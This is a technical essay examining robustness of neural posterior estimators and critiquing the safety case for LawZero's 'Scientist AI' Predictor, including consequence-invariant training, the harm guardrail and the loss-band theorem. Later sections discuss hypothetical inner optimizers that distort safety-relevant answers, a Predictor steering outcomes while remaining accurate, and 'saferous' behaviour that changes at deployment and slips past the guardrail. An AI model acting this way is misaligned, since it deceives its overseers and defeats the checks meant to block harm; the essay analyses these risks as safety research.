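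None of these studies looked for an internal score. They show that a network's outputs can diverge from the posterior, and several computations could cause that. The flattened network in the one-dimensional example errs without comparing any candidates. Many of the real networks are normalizing flows, which turn random noise into samples through a series of invertible transformations and don't obviously need a list of hypotheses. A score that omits a factor, as in the three-fault example, would produce similar failures, but so would a direct mapping from data to answer. The hypotheses in these studies were also mostly a few real numbers or the pixels of a small image, rather than theories that a network would have to search for.

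### Methods that make the networks more robust

Kelly and colleagues combine two remedies. The first, preconditioning, gives more weight to simulations whose summaries s are close to the observed ones. If the weight w depends only on s, the posterior being learned does not change, because w cancels:

w(s) p(θ, s) / ∫ w(s) p(θ′, s) dθ′ = p(θ | s).

Preconditioning focuses the network's training on the relevant region, but it cannot produce simulations that the model rules out. The second remedy assumes each observed summary may contain an error, infers the error-free value, and gives that to the network.

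One test used a Weibull distribution, which allows only positive values, with an unknown shape parameter. The researchers replaced 5% of the data with values around −1, so the observed minimum was impossible under the model. Each method could use 20,000 simulations, and the results are averages over 100 data sets. Where a result has two numbers, they are for two ways of choosing the weights.

| Method | Root-mean-square error | Share of 95% intervals containing the target |
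|---|---|---|
| Standard NPE | 1.01 | 0% |
| Error correction only | 5.29 | 30% |
| Preconditioning only | 0.46 and 0.40 | 17% and 19% |
| Both | 0.09 and 0.07 | 98% and 85% |

Neither remedy was enough alone. Combining them worked well, but this requires training a network for one particular observation, which gives up most of the benefit of amortization. The target was the parameter value that best reproduces the mean and variance of the contaminated data, so the test measures whether the method recovers a sensible value. It does not measure agreement with the posterior, because no posterior exists for an impossible observation.

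O'Callaghan, Mandel and Gilmore (2025), in *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models*, keep inference amortized by learning the simulator's errors from many unlabelled observations. Their method trains a network to imitate the simulator, fits a model of how real observations differ from simulated ones, and then trains the inference network on simulations with those differences added. They used 100,000 simulations and 10,000 real observations on each of four tasks, and tested the networks on 1,000 further observations with known parameters.

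The calibration score is zero for well-calibrated posteriors and negative for overconfident ones. Standard NPE scored between −0.45 and −0.29, and the recommended version of the new method scored between 0.00 and 0.19. If the score averages actual minus nominal coverage over all levels, as the results suggest, −0.5 would mean that the network's regions never contain the true value. Standard NPE scored −0.45 on an epidemic model task where the only fault in the data was that 5% of weekend infections appeared in Monday's count.

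A network can be overconfident even if it matches the exact posterior. In the pendulum task, the model assumed 5% measurement noise, but the data contained 20%. With plenty of data, the exact posterior under that assumption would be so narrow that its 95% intervals would contain the truth only about 38% of the time. Standard NPE had a smaller average error than the new method on this task (0.06 versus 0.09), so its main fault there was overconfidence.

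A learned error model also needs an assumption about the kind of error. O'Callaghan and colleagues assumed normally distributed errors and note that any discrepancy outside the chosen family can bias the posterior. A method with a fixed noise model was well calibrated on the first task, where its noise suited the fault, but scored −0.49 on another. All these remedies aim to estimate the posterior for corrected data or a corrected model, not the posterior of the model as originally stated.

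### What the diagnostics miss

Simulation-based calibration tests a network on data from its own simulator. The researcher draws θ from the prior, simulates data, takes perhaps 99 samples from the network's posterior, and counts how many fall below θ. Over many repetitions, a correct posterior produces every count from 0 to 99 equally often, while an overconfident one produces too many counts near 0 and 99. With amortization, this test takes little compute, even with hundreds of simulated data sets.

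Kühmichel and colleagues stress that passing this test is necessary but not sufficient. A network that always returns the prior passes it perfectly. The test also covers only data from the simulator. In the one-dimensional example, flattening lowers the share of 95% intervals containing the true value from 95% to about 94.95%. With 1,000 simulated data sets, the sampling error of that share is about 0.7 percentage points, so the test would not detect the flattening that makes the answer badly wrong at x = 10.

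Coverage tests directly measure how often intervals contain the true value. Running them on real data requires knowing the true parameters, which Elsemüller and colleagues note is typically impossible in simulation-based inference. Coverage is also an average, so errors can cancel out. If half of a set of 95% intervals are too wide and always contain the true value, and the other half contain it 90% of the time, overall coverage is still 95%.

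Intervals can have good coverage and still tell us little about a parameter. In a second test by Kelly and colleagues, on a model of six linked time series, standard NPE's 95% intervals for the noise level contained the true value, 0.1, every time. The prior was uniform between 0 and 1, and the network's estimates had a bias of 0.40 and a root-mean-square error of 0.49. The prior alone would give the same bias and error, so the network had apparently learned almost nothing about the noise level from the data.

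A typicality check compares the network's summary of the actual observation with its summaries of simulated data and raises a warning if the real one is an outlier. An observation of x = 10 would easily fail this check, since it lies seven standard deviations from the centre of the training data. But O'Callaghan and colleagues warn that a wrong model can still produce summaries that look normal. If the real noise has a standard deviation of 5, many observations will still fall between −3 and 3 and pass. The network then gives the assumed model's posterior correctly, but that posterior is misleading because the model assumes the wrong noise level.

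Domain adaptation can defeat a typicality check because it trains the summaries of real and simulated data to look alike. In the image experiment with the new collection of digits, the strongest penalty on statistical distance reduced the measured difference between the two sets of summaries to zero, but it did so by removing the information from them. The error was 0.393, compared with 0.252 for standard NPE, whose real and simulated summaries differed clearly.

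Elsemüller and colleagues therefore recommend a second check, which simulates new data from the inferred parameters and compares them with the real data. It detected the failures of adapted networks under a wrong prior, but in the Gaussian experiment it did not respond to a wrong likelihood. It also cannot always distinguish a bad network from a bad model. At x = 10, data simulated from the flattened network's estimated posterior would centre on 1.5, 6.9 standard deviations from the real observation. Data simulated from the exact posterior would centre on 5, still 4.1 standard deviations away. Distinguishing the two problems requires computing the posterior weights for that observation, which can also be used to correct the network's samples by importance weighting.

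## What a proper scoring loss fixes and what it leaves free

The posterior estimators that failed on unfamiliar data were trained with a loss that only the exact posterior minimizes. The case for Scientist AI relies on losses with the same property, so the strength of that case depends on what the property guarantees for a real network.

### Why the true probability gets the lowest loss

A scoring rule grades a probability forecast by what happened. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probabilities she believes, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. In slides on forecasting, Gneiting describes a forecaster whose company expects her best assessment, which she has a reason to report only if doing so minimizes her expected penalty. According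 to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), McCarthy characterized the proper rules for finite sets of outcomes in 1956, and Gneiting and Raftery gave a complete characterization in 2007.

Some natural-looking scoring rules are not proper. Suppose the penalty is one minus the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, and she believes the probability of rain is 0.6. If she reports r, her expected penalty is 0.6(1 − r) + 0.4r = 0.6 − 0.2r, which is lowest at r = 1, so she does best by claiming that rain is certain. With the logarithmic loss, −ln of the probability given to the outcome, her expected penalty is 0.67 nats if she reports 0.6 and 0.98 nats if she reports 0.9.

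The general proof for the logarithmic loss is short. Let p be the true probabilities and q the reported ones. The expected loss is −Σ p ln q, which exceeds the expected loss of reporting p by Σ p ln(p/q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Because ln t ≤ t − 1, with equality only at t = 1,

Σ p ln(p/q) = −Σ p ln(q/p) ≥ −Σ p (q/p − 1) = 1 − Σ q ≥ 0,

where the sums run over the outcomes with p > 0. Equality requires q = p for every outcome.

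A network's average loss over many queries is the average of these divergences plus a term the network cannot change. To minimize the loss, the network must therefore give the true conditional probability on every query that has a positive chance of appearing in training. "True" here means true under the process that supplies the answers. If a simulator draws hypotheses from the prior and data from the likelihood, the frequencies match the posterior, as in the example of the 10,000 nights. If a learned model generates the examples, a network that minimizes the loss reproduces that model's probabilities, including its mistakes.

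### The claim of a single correct answer

The 2025 paper argues that a network has no freedom to favour an outcome when each query has one correct answer. This argument depends on a training objective whose global optimum gives exactly that answer. Bengio and colleagues point to GFlowNets and related methods, in which the network samples from the desired distribution if the training loss is exactly zero.

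We can see why from a simple loss of this kind. Let w(h) be the posterior weight of a hypothesis h, q(h) the probability that the network generates it, and Z a learned estimate of the total weight. The loss is the square of ln(Z q(h)) − ln w(h). If the loss is zero for every hypothesis, then Z q(h) = w(h). Summing over all hypotheses gives Z = Σ w(h), so q(h) is the posterior probability. The network never has to compute this sum directly.

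Bengio and colleagues also expect accuracy to keep improving with more compute, because their network can train on as many generated examples as the compute budget allows. It isn't limited by the amount of available text, as a network that learns from human writing is.

The 2026 paper states the condition formally as Requirement 3.34. The training objective J must satisfy

J(Pₙ) = 0, and J(Q) > 0 for every Q ≠ Pₙ,

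where Q is any function that assigns a probability to each query in a fixed family. So J is zero only if Q gives the posterior probability on every one of those queries. The average divergence would qualify, provided that every query has some weight in the average. Bengio and colleagues state this as a requirement on future designs and leave the formula for J open.

Both papers make an exception for queries whose conditions have probability zero. The conditional probability is then 0/0, so any answer satisfies the objective. The 2025 paper treats this as a vulnerability because the network could choose an answer based on the answer's effects. Its remedy is to ask only consistent questions. That may be difficult when a query asks the system to assume that its output will not influence the world, as the paper recommends elsewhere. If that assumption contradicts the training data, the answer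 is undefined.

### Queries that training rarely samples

Requirement 3.34 covers every query in the family, but a training run samples only some of them. Another requirement in the 2026 paper defines J as an average over a distribution of training queries and sets a minimum combined weight for the safety-relevant ones. Any particular safety-relevant query can still have almost no weight.

In the three-fault example, ignoring the base rates added 1.20 nats to a network's loss on the query with unequal base rates. If one training query in 10,000 is of this kind, ignoring base rates raises the average loss by 0.00012 nats. The loss on a single query with equal base rates has a standard deviation of about 0.5 nats, so measuring the average loss to within 0.00012 nats would take about 18 million queries.

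Even a small increase in loss can correct the score. The gradient for β, the parameter that sets how much the base rate counts, is no longer zero, so a long enough training run will bring β to the correct value of 1 if nothing else acts on it. But if training also adds a penalty of 0.0005β² to discourage large parameters, β settles at about 0.21, and the network gives fault A a probability of 0.26 instead of 0.80. If one query in ten had unequal base rates, β would settle at about 0.99 under the same penalty.

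Designers who know of such a gap can sample more of the neglected queries. Because the loss is strictly proper, changing the sampling does not change which scores minimize it, as long as every query keeps some weight.

Training only on hypotheses that the network generates can also produce a low average loss when the network almost never generates a probable hypothesis. In the wet lawn example, rain, the sprinkler and neither have weights of 0.27, 0.09 and 0.09, so the sprinkler's true probability is 0.2. Suppose the network generates rain 75% of the time, neither 25% of the time and the sprinkler once in a million tries, with Z = 0.36. The loss is practically zero for rain and neither and about 155 for the sprinkler, but the average loss in training is just 0.00015 because the sprinkler is generated so rarely.

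Even if an inference machine trained on this network's samples reached the exact minimum of its own loss, it would still give a wet road a probability of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70 instead of the correct 0.58.

A GFlowNet can also train on hypotheses it did not generate. If the sprinkler were one in every 300 training hypotheses, the average loss would rise to about 0.5, giving training a strong signal to correct the omission. Bengio and colleagues suggest including every existing human scientific theory among the candidates, but note that this would not guarantee finding better theories that nobody has thought of.

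The 2026 paper argues that its approach turns the usual problem of generalizing from training to deployment into an optimization problem, because Pₙ is already the right answer for deployed queries and getting closer to it takes more compute but no more data. That is true of the target, but the network still has to generalize from the queries it sampled to the deployed ones. The paper's accuracy argument relies on Assumption 4.13 for this, which says that the share of deployed queries with an error above some shrinking limit goes to zero as training continues.

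Bengio and colleagues use this assumption to derive what they call epistemic caution, which means that confident answers the posterior does not support become vanishingly rare. At a level of 0.1, for example, an unsupported confident answer is one above 0.95 when the posterior is below 0.9, or one below 0.05 when the posterior is above 0.1. Either way the error exceeds 0.05, so the result follows directly from the assumption. They acknowledge that rare queries may still get overconfident answers after any finite amount of training. The definition also allows errors in less confident answers. Even the three-fault network that ignores base rates meets it at the 0.1 level, because none of its probabilities is below 0.05 or above 0.95.

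### Networks that stop above the minimum

A finite training run is unlikely to reach the minimum. For some queries the Predictor cannot reach it at all, because its outputs lie strictly between 0 and 1 and the posterior probability of a proven theorem is 1.

An average loss close to the minimum still limits how many queries can have a large excess loss. If the average excess is 0.001 nats, at most one training query in 1,000 can have an excess of 1 nat or more, since otherwise those queries alone would push the average above 0.001. This limit gets weaker when deployed queries differ from training queries. If some kinds of query are up to 100 times as common in deployment as in training, the limit rises to one query in ten. If deployment includes queries that never occurred in training, there is no limit.

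More compute can reduce the average excess loss without reducing the worst errors. Suppose a larger network lowers the average from 0.01 to 0.001 nats. The one query in 10,000 with unequal base rates contributes 0.00012 nats to both averages, so the improvement could come entirely from ordinary queries.

With the logarithmic loss, researchers may not know how large the excess is, because the measured loss includes the unavoidable uncertainty about the answers. The size of that uncertainty is unknown unless someone can compute the true posterior. The GFlowNet loss is better in this respect because its minimum is zero, but the missing sprinkler shows that a value near zero can be misleading.

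Strictly proper losses are all minimized by the same prediction, but they can rank two imperfect networks differently. Suppose an action has a 1% chance of doing harm. One network puts the chance at 0.01% and another puts it at 5%.

| Estimate of a 1% chance | Excess logarithmic loss (nats) | Excess squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.036 | 0.0001 |
| 5% | 0.025 | 0.0016 |

The logarithmic loss favours the network that overestimates the danger, and squared error favours the one that underestimates it a hundredfold. Strict propriety does not determine which loss to use, though the choice could matter a great deal for a system meant to block harmful actions.

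The 2025 paper proposes estimating the network's remaining error, which it calls computational uncertainty, and using stricter safety thresholds where that error is large. This should help with errors that also occur in training. But the three-fault network is exact on queries with equal base rates, so an error estimator trained only on those queries would learn to output zero everywhere. The 2026 paper adds a separate argument about predictors whose loss is above the minimum, based on how rare dangerous ones are at each level of loss.

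### What near-optimal loss says about calibration

A network far from the global minimum of its loss can still be calibrated, which means that statements it gives a probability of 70% are true 70% of the time. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) replaces the global minimum with a weaker condition. It requires that post-processing the network's predictions, for instance by changing every 0.8 to 0.75, would not reduce the loss much. The condition covers only Lipschitz adjustments, which keep nearly equal predictions close together. A network that meets this condition is approximately calibrated in a sense called smooth calibration. Conversely, if a network is nearly calibrated in this sense, these adjustments can reduce its loss only a little.

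For squared error, the argument takes only a few steps. Let f be the prediction, y the outcome (0 or 1), and η(f) a correction between −1 and 1 whose slope is never steeper than 1. Let c be the average of (y − f)η(f), which is positive if the outcomes tend to differ from the predictions in the direction of the correction. Replacing f with f + cη(f) changes the average squared error by

−2c² + c² × (average of η²) ≤ −c².

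The smooth calibration error is the largest c that any such η can produce. So if no adjustment can lower the squared error by more than 0.0001, the smooth calibration error is at most 0.01.

Błasiok and colleagues consider it plausible that well-trained deep networks meet their condition, which would explain why such networks are often calibrated without special effort. The condition doesn't require a perfect minimum, which is encouraging for inference networks. But calibration is much weaker than agreement with the posterior. If half of all queries have a posterior probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.1, a network that always answers 0.5 is perfectly calibrated. Adjusting its output can't distinguish the two kinds of query, because the output is the same for both. Its average loss is 0.37 nats higher than that of the exact posterior.

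Calibration is also an average over some distribution of queries, so the likelihood-only network counts as perfectly calibrated on queries with equal base rates.

### The same outputs from different internal scores

The 2026 paper defines a Predictor as a function from queries to probabilities, and J depends only on that function, so two networks that compute the same function in different ways have the same J. For example, one might score hypotheses by posterior weight, while the other scores them by the squared weight and takes the square root in a later layer.

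That difference is harmless because the later layer undoes the squaring on every query. An odd internal score would never reduce accuracy if the network's outputs were correct on every query. The score matters because training makes the outputs only approximately correct on a sample of queries, and different internal computations can give different outputs on other queries, as different values of β do in the three-fault example.

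Bengio and colleagues recognize that their conditions concern outputs, and that the Predictor's hidden layers might contain knowledge that never appears in its answers. They also consider an inner optimizer that gives generally coherent explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety, and they acknowledge that they have not fully solved the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

Their partial remedy is to make more of the reasoning explicit. When the Explainer proposes a statement, the Predictor must assign it a probability, as it does for any other query. If the stated steps do not support the conclusion, their probabilities will be inconsistent with one another, which raises J. In the three-fault example, the network might give the right base rates and likelihoods for A and C but still rank C above A in its direct answer. A loss that compares these answers would penalize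 the contradiction, provided training sampled such a query.

This leaves less freedom than a loss on final answers alone, but Requirement 3.34 constrains the probabilities of statements and does not determine which statements the Explainer proposes. A Predictor could also search internally while it assesses a single statement, and J would again apply only to the result.

### When the best limited search does not rank by posterior weight

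When a network has room for only a few hypotheses, the loss does not always favour keeping the most probable ones. Suppose three hypotheses have posterior weights of 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30. The first two each give an event a probability of 0.9, and the third gives it 0.1. Averaging all three predictions by posterior weight gives 0.70 × 0.9 + 0.30 × 0.1 = 0.66. Now suppose the network can keep only two hypotheses and averages their predictions by posterior weight.

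| Hypotheses kept | Answer | Excess loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.66 | 0 |
| The two with weight 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.211 |
| One with weight 0.35 and the third | 0.53 | 0.034 |

Keeping the two most probable hypotheses gives six times the loss of replacing the second with a less probable one that disagrees with the first. The second most probable hypothesis adds nothing to this answer because it makes the same prediction as the first. If queries like this were common in training, the loss would favour a score that rewards disagreement as well as posterior probability.

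Ranking by posterior weight does have an advantage when the search cannot tell in advance what the hypotheses will predict. If the dropped hypotheses have a total posterior probability of δ, the full answer is

(1 − δ) × (average over the kept) + δ × (average over the dropped),

so the error is δ times the difference between the two averages, and never more than δ. Keeping the heaviest hypotheses makes δ as small as possible and so gives the best guarantee. It is also close to optimal whenever a few hypotheses have nearly all the weight. But training rewards a low average loss on the training queries, whatever the guarantee.

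The network could do better still if it also learned how much to count each hypothesis it keeps. If it gives the one with posterior weight 0.35 a share of 0.70, and the third a share of 0.30, its output is exactly 0.66. The excess loss is then zero, even though the other heavy hypothesis is missing and the one that remains has an internal score of twice its posterior weight, because it in effect stands in for both.

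Such a score works only when the two hypotheses agree. Suppose a new query asks about a different event. The kept hypothesis gives it a probability of 0.9, while the missing hypothesis and the third each give it 0.1. The correct answer is 0.35 × 0.9 + 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.38, but with its learned shares the network would still answer 0.66. Training would penalize this shortcut if it included enough queries on which the two hypotheses disagree, and a network with room for more hypotheses would need the shortcut less. The example is hypothetical and is not evidence of how often trained networks contain such scores.

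### A case where the objective does fix the order

Some training objectives do reward searching in order of probability. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies a small transformer that explores a hidden tree. Each internal node has k branches, and one leaf is the goal. The network moves up or down one step at a time, observes only its position and whether it has hit a dead end, and gets a reward of 1 when it reaches the goal. It has two attention heads, the parts of a transformer that retrieve information from earlier steps. One head can learn to track which branches the network has tried, and the other can learn when to turn back.

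If the goal is equally likely to be down any branch, the order of search doesn't affect the expected number of moves. If some branches are more likely than others, the order affects the number of moves but not the eventual reward. Infinitely many search policies always find the goal, and without discounting they all score the same. Yang and colleagues prove that with a discount factor slightly below 1, the only optimal policy tries the branches in decreasing order of probability.

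The probabilities from their experiment illustrate the effect. With three branches, they are about 0.369, 0.332 and 0.299, and the discount factor is 0.9 per move. In a tree with a single level, the goal takes one, three or five moves to reach, depending on whether the first, second or third try succeeds. The expected discounted reward is

0.369 × 1 + 0.332 × 0.81 + 0.299 × 0.656 = 0.834

in the best order and 0.810 in the reverse order. Without the discount it is 1 in both cases.

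In this case the objective determines how a network should rank candidates because it penalizes search time. A proper scoring loss has no such penalty. Ranking also matters when the network can consider only a limited number of hypotheses, but as the example with two places shows, the loss may then be lower for an order other than that of the posterior weights.

Even here, the learned score need not match the probabilities. Yang and colleagues construct a network that follows the optimal order by giving the branches equally spaced priorities, whatever their probabilities. These priorities are enough for ranking but would be wrong for weighting an answer. The order is also stored in the parameters, so a network like this would keep following it if a different branch became the most likely after training.

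The proof that training finds a successful search covers only equally likely branches. When the branches are not equally likely, the evidence that training finds the right order comes from experiments, in which the learned parameters resembled the construction.

The proof also shows that a modest addition to the training examples can extend the network's success to deeper trees. After training only on trees with one level, the network succeeds on them almost always, but its success rate on trees with l levels is at most of the order of 1/kˡ⁻¹. With ten branches and four levels, that limit is around one in a thousand. After further training on trees with two levels, the network succeeds almost always at every depth up to the maximum that the analysis allows, because it has learned the one step it was missing, turning back from a node after exhausting all its branches.

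It may be harder to work out what an inference network has learned than it was in this study, where the tree lies outside the network, the network is rewarded for reaching the goal, and its architecture of two simplified attention heads leaves few other ways to solve the task.

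## The proponents' argument for predictors that are not fully trained

In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues address the worry that an inner optimizer might form before training reaches the minimum, and give good answers in general while distorting the few that matter for safety. They argue on statistical grounds that serious harm would take many errors that fit together, and that such combinations should be rare among Predictors of any given accuracy unless something in training selects for them. This argument does not require anyone to work out what a partly trained network has learned.

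The safety argument is shorter for a Predictor trained without limit. Its answers approach the posterior, so the deployed system becomes as safe as one that uses the exact posterior, which the paper assumes is safe enough. But training might produce dangerous Predictors before then, so the main theorem is meant to cover every step of training.

### Training without rewards for consequences

In consequence-invariant training, the loss, the update rule and the choice among saved versions of the network must not reward consequences, whether real, predicted or desired. Training on users' approval breaks this rule, and so does keeping whichever version made the fewest errors after release. The rule still allows training the Predictor to forecast the effects of its own answers.

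LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the danger with a player on Brazil's World Cup team who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the game. Rewarding accurate forecasts would encourage this. The Predictor's loss instead compares its answers with the posterior for a fixed dataset, which those answers cannot change. Events after deployment can enter only the dataset of a later training run.

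The paper also gives a formal version of the rule, based on relabelling the future in ways that leave the past and the prior unchanged. In one example, a marker moves one step left or right along a line at each tick. If the Predictor gives a step to the right any probability between 1/4 and 3/4, that becomes the true probability, so every forecast in this range is accurate. A Predictor could therefore steer the marker to +50 while staying accurate, by forecasting a 75% chance of a step right when the marker is left of +50 and a 25% chance when it is right of +50. But left and right are interchangeable under the prior, so a consequence-invariant Predictor must treat them as mirror images. If it forecasts 75% at −10, it must forecast 25% at +10, which rules out steering towards +50. It could still steer towards 0, because swapping left and right leaves 0 in place.

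Bengio and colleagues expect any real Predictor to break this symmetry through lopsided errors, so they require it only of the training process. Training can follow this rule and still produce an internal score, because gradient descent can create one by lowering the loss on fixed data, without any signal about deployment. The rule removes one reason for the score to favour particular outcomes, but it does not make the score accurate.

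### Epistemic caution and the guardrail

Epistemic caution concerns confident answers that the posterior does not support. At level ρ, a query counts as a failure if

Q(y | x) < ρ/2 while Pₙ(y | x) > ρ,

or in the mirror-image case near 1. Bengio gave an informal version in his 2025 talk, according to which the system may withhold knowledge but will not lie.

The choice of the level ρ matters for small risks. Suppose the posterior probability of harm is 1% and the Predictor estimates 0.01%. This is a failure at ρ = 0.005 but not at ρ = 0.1, where the posterior also makes harm improbable. The paper requires caution at every level, but only in the limit of long training.

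Some failures remain after any finite amount of training, so the design adds a guardrail. Designers specify a harmful event H. Before the system releases an answer, the Predictor estimates the probability of H if the answer is released and if it is withheld. If release would raise the log-odds of H by α or more, the system withholds the answer. In an example from LawZero, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, but also a 30% chance that releasing this figure would cause harm, so the system returns no prediction. If the chance of harm were 1% without the answer, release would raise the log-odds from −4.60 to −0.85, an increase of 3.75.

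The guardrail therefore relies on the Predictor's own harm estimates. A score that makes those estimates too low also weakens the guardrail.

The paper defines a Predictor as dangerous if deploying it behind this guardrail would raise the log-odds of H under the exact posterior by more than a second limit, A_safe, compared with a system that never answers. The definition does not mention inner optimizers, so a Predictor that causes the same harm through inaccuracy also counts as dangerous.

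### The loss-band bound

The theorem compares trained Predictors with randomly initialized ones. It divides the range of possible losses into narrow intervals, called loss bands. Let R be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, and let C be a limit on the factor by which training raises that share within a band. Theorem 5.26 states that at every step of training,

P(the Predictor is dangerous) ≤ C × R.

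In each band, the share of trained Predictors that are dangerous is at most C times the initial share, and so at most C × R. The overall chance of ending up with a dangerous Predictor is an average over the bands, so it is also at most C × R. For example, if at most one random Predictor in a million is dangerous in any band, and training multiplies this share by at most 50, the chance is at most 1 in 20,000.

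How useful the bound is depends on the sizes of R and C. The paper's formal condition requires only a finite C, and one always exists when there are finitely many bands, because no share can exceed 1. But that C may be so large that the bound is useless.

Trained networks are nothing like random ones. Comparing Predictors in the same band accounts for this, because a well-trained Predictor is compared only with random networks that happen to be equally accurate. But a large network with random parameters practically never has a low loss, so nobody can measure R in the low-loss bands by drawing networks and testing them. Bengio and colleagues suggest borrowing sampling methods from statistical physics. They note that such tests could refute the claim that R is small but could not establish it.

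The proponents expect R to be small because serious harm requires many errors. In one example, the guardrail monitors a mental-health chatbot, and harm requires it to misjudge 100 critical messages for each of 100 users. If 1% of the Predictors in a band made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The paper uses this calculation to illustrate scale, and its theorem does not assume independence.

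### How rare coordinated errors would be

Appendix B of the paper estimates the rarity geometrically. Picture a Predictor's errors as an arrow that starts at the exact posterior, in a space with d dimensions, roughly one for each query. Predictors in the same band have arrows of about the same length. Harm depends on m of the dimensions, and v is the share of the arrow's squared length that lies in them. If every direction is equally likely, v averages m/d. Lemma B.5 limits the chance that v reaches a higher threshold a:

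P(v ≥ a) ≤ exp(−dD/2), where D = a ln(a / (m/d)) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a) / (1 − m/d)).

Take 1,000 dimensions, 10 of them relevant to harm, and a threshold of 0.1. The average share is then 0.01, and

D = 0.1 × ln 10 + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.99) = 0.2303 − 0.0858 = 0.1445.

Multiplying by 500 gives 72.2, so the dangerous share is at most e^−72.2, or about 4 × 10⁻³². With 10,000 dimensions and the same 10 harm-relevant ones, the bound would be about e^−1,833.

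Three other terms count against this exponent. The full bound on the dangerous share in a band is

exp(K + K₀ + ln N − 72.2),

where K measures enrichment by training, K₀ measures how far the random initialization departs from the even spread of directions, and N is the number of different error patterns that would produce the harm. If K₀ and ln N are zero, training cancels the protection once K reaches about 72, an enrichment by a factor of about 2 × 10³¹.

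The paper's claim about K does not by itself rule that out, although it sounds impossible. Bengio and colleagues expect K to grow in proportion to m, not to the much larger d. With m = 10, an exponent of 72 amounts to 7.2 for each harm-relevant dimension, or a factor of about 1,400 each. Proportionality to m would, however, leave a wide margin if d were much larger.

The number of patterns can also use up much of the margin. If errors on any 10 of the 1,000 queries would cause the harm, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ patterns, and ln N is about 54. Training then needs an exponent of only about 18, or a factor of about 90 million. For most harms, only some sets of errors would cause the harm, so the real number of patterns should be lower.

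The threshold of 0.1 is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. If harm requires a log-odds error of about 3.2 on each of the ten relevant queries, their combined squared error is about 100. With a typical error of 1 per query, the squared errors on all 1,000 queries total about 1,000, and 100 is a tenth of that. In a less accurate Predictor, the same ten errors make up a smaller share of the total.

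| Typical error per query | Share of squared error needed for harm | Upper bound on the dangerous share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 4 × 10⁻³² |
| 1.5 | 4.4% | 9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 2 | 2.5% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 1.1% | 97% |

So the geometry protects accurate Predictors far better than inaccurate ones, although the theorem covers every step of training. The true shares would be lower than these bounds, partly because v counts overestimates of harm as well as underestimates. Early Predictors may have another safeguard, because networks can start with answers near 50%. According to the paper, this is far from the very low harm estimates a dangerous Predictor needs.

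### One score behind many answers

These counts treat errors on different queries as separate events, or at least as spread over many directions. But a network that searches internally might use one score for all its queries, and a flaw in that score would produce many errors at once. Suppose one Predictor in 100 in a band has a score that underrates the theory on which all 10,000 chatbot judgments depend. The share of dangerous Predictors in that band could then be 1%, not 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. This objection appears to be unpublished, but it follows from combining the paper's counting argument with the conjecture about internal search.

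The flaw would have to affect mainly harm-relevant queries. If it shifted all 1,000 answers equally, the ten relevant ones would still account for only 1% of the squared error, and the Predictor would move to a higher-loss band. But errors could well concentrate on the harm-relevant queries, because every guardrail query is about the same event H. If the network underrates one theory of how H could happen, its harm estimates will be too low wherever that theory matters.

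The geometric bound is very sensitive to such a concentration. Suppose errors along one of the ten harm-relevant directions have a larger standard deviation than errors along each of the other 999.

| Standard deviation in one harm-relevant direction, relative to the others | Share of Predictors above the 0.1 threshold |
|---|---|
| 1 | at most 4 × 10⁻³² |
| 3 | about 0.09% |
| 5 | about 4.5% |
| 10 | about 32% |

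If the ten queries share an error about three times as large as the separate error on each query, the ratio is 10. This does not show that trained networks have such errors, but a shared error in just one of 1,000 directions would remove nearly all the protection.

Bengio and colleagues concede the general point in Remark B.4. If harm-relevant errors line up with flat directions of the loss, in which a network can change a lot while its loss hardly changes, then typical Predictors come much closer to the danger threshold and the bound weakens. They answer that the loss should penalize such errors. But a flaw that shows up in only a few training queries, like the neglected base rates, adds almost nothing to the average loss.

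The penalty for contradictions among the Explainer's stated steps may also fail to catch a shared flaw, because such a flaw need not cause contradictions. A network that gives too little weight to a whole class of theories may answer exactly as Bayes' rule requires under a different prior. Its answers would then be consistent with one another but too low, and only a comparison with the right posterior would reveal the error.

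Training can also make a shared flaw more common without any reward for consequences. In the three-fault example with equal base rates, every value of β, the weight on the base rates, gives the same training loss. Suppose fault A injures people, β starts at a uniformly random value between 0 and 1, and Predictors with β below 0.01 underrate A badly enough to be dangerous. These Predictors make up 1% of the band. A penalty on large parameters moves β towards zero in every run, so their share rises to nearly 100%. Here R is 0.01, C is 100, and the theorem's bound is 1. Better coverage of safety-relevant queries would prevent this.

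*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) contains a similar argument, although it is not about the loss-band theorem. It defines "saferous" as safe while some condition E holds and dangerous otherwise, modeled on the philosopher Nelson Goodman's "grue", which applies to things that are green if observed before a certain date and blue otherwise. If E holds throughout training and stops holding at deployment, training on safe responses is equally training on saferous ones. Because a single condition changes all the answers, describing 10,000 errors takes only the extra bits needed to specify E, even though they look like 10,000 coincidences when counted by query. If each extra bit made a Predictor half as common, a 50-bit condition would make it about 10¹⁵ times rarer, however many answers it changed. Whether random networks of equal loss follow anything like this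 rule is an open question.

*AI Safety* (2026) discusses consequence-invariant training as part of a wider safety architecture, and proposes supplementing the Predictor's assessments with other controls that are partly independent of the Predictor. These controls would help against shared flaws, provided they do not have the same flaws themselves.

### Testing the enrichment assumption

Bengio and colleagues propose a test of how much training favours dangerous Predictors. Researchers would compare Predictors with nearly the same loss and check whether anything visible to the optimizer, such as gradients or the curvature of the loss, predicts which ones score as dangerous on some measurable proxy. If something did predict this well, that would indicate a large K. Nobody appears to have published results from such a test. LawZero describes the paper as a formal case that rests on assumptions,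 not an absolute guarantee, and says the paper proposes experiments to check those assumptions.

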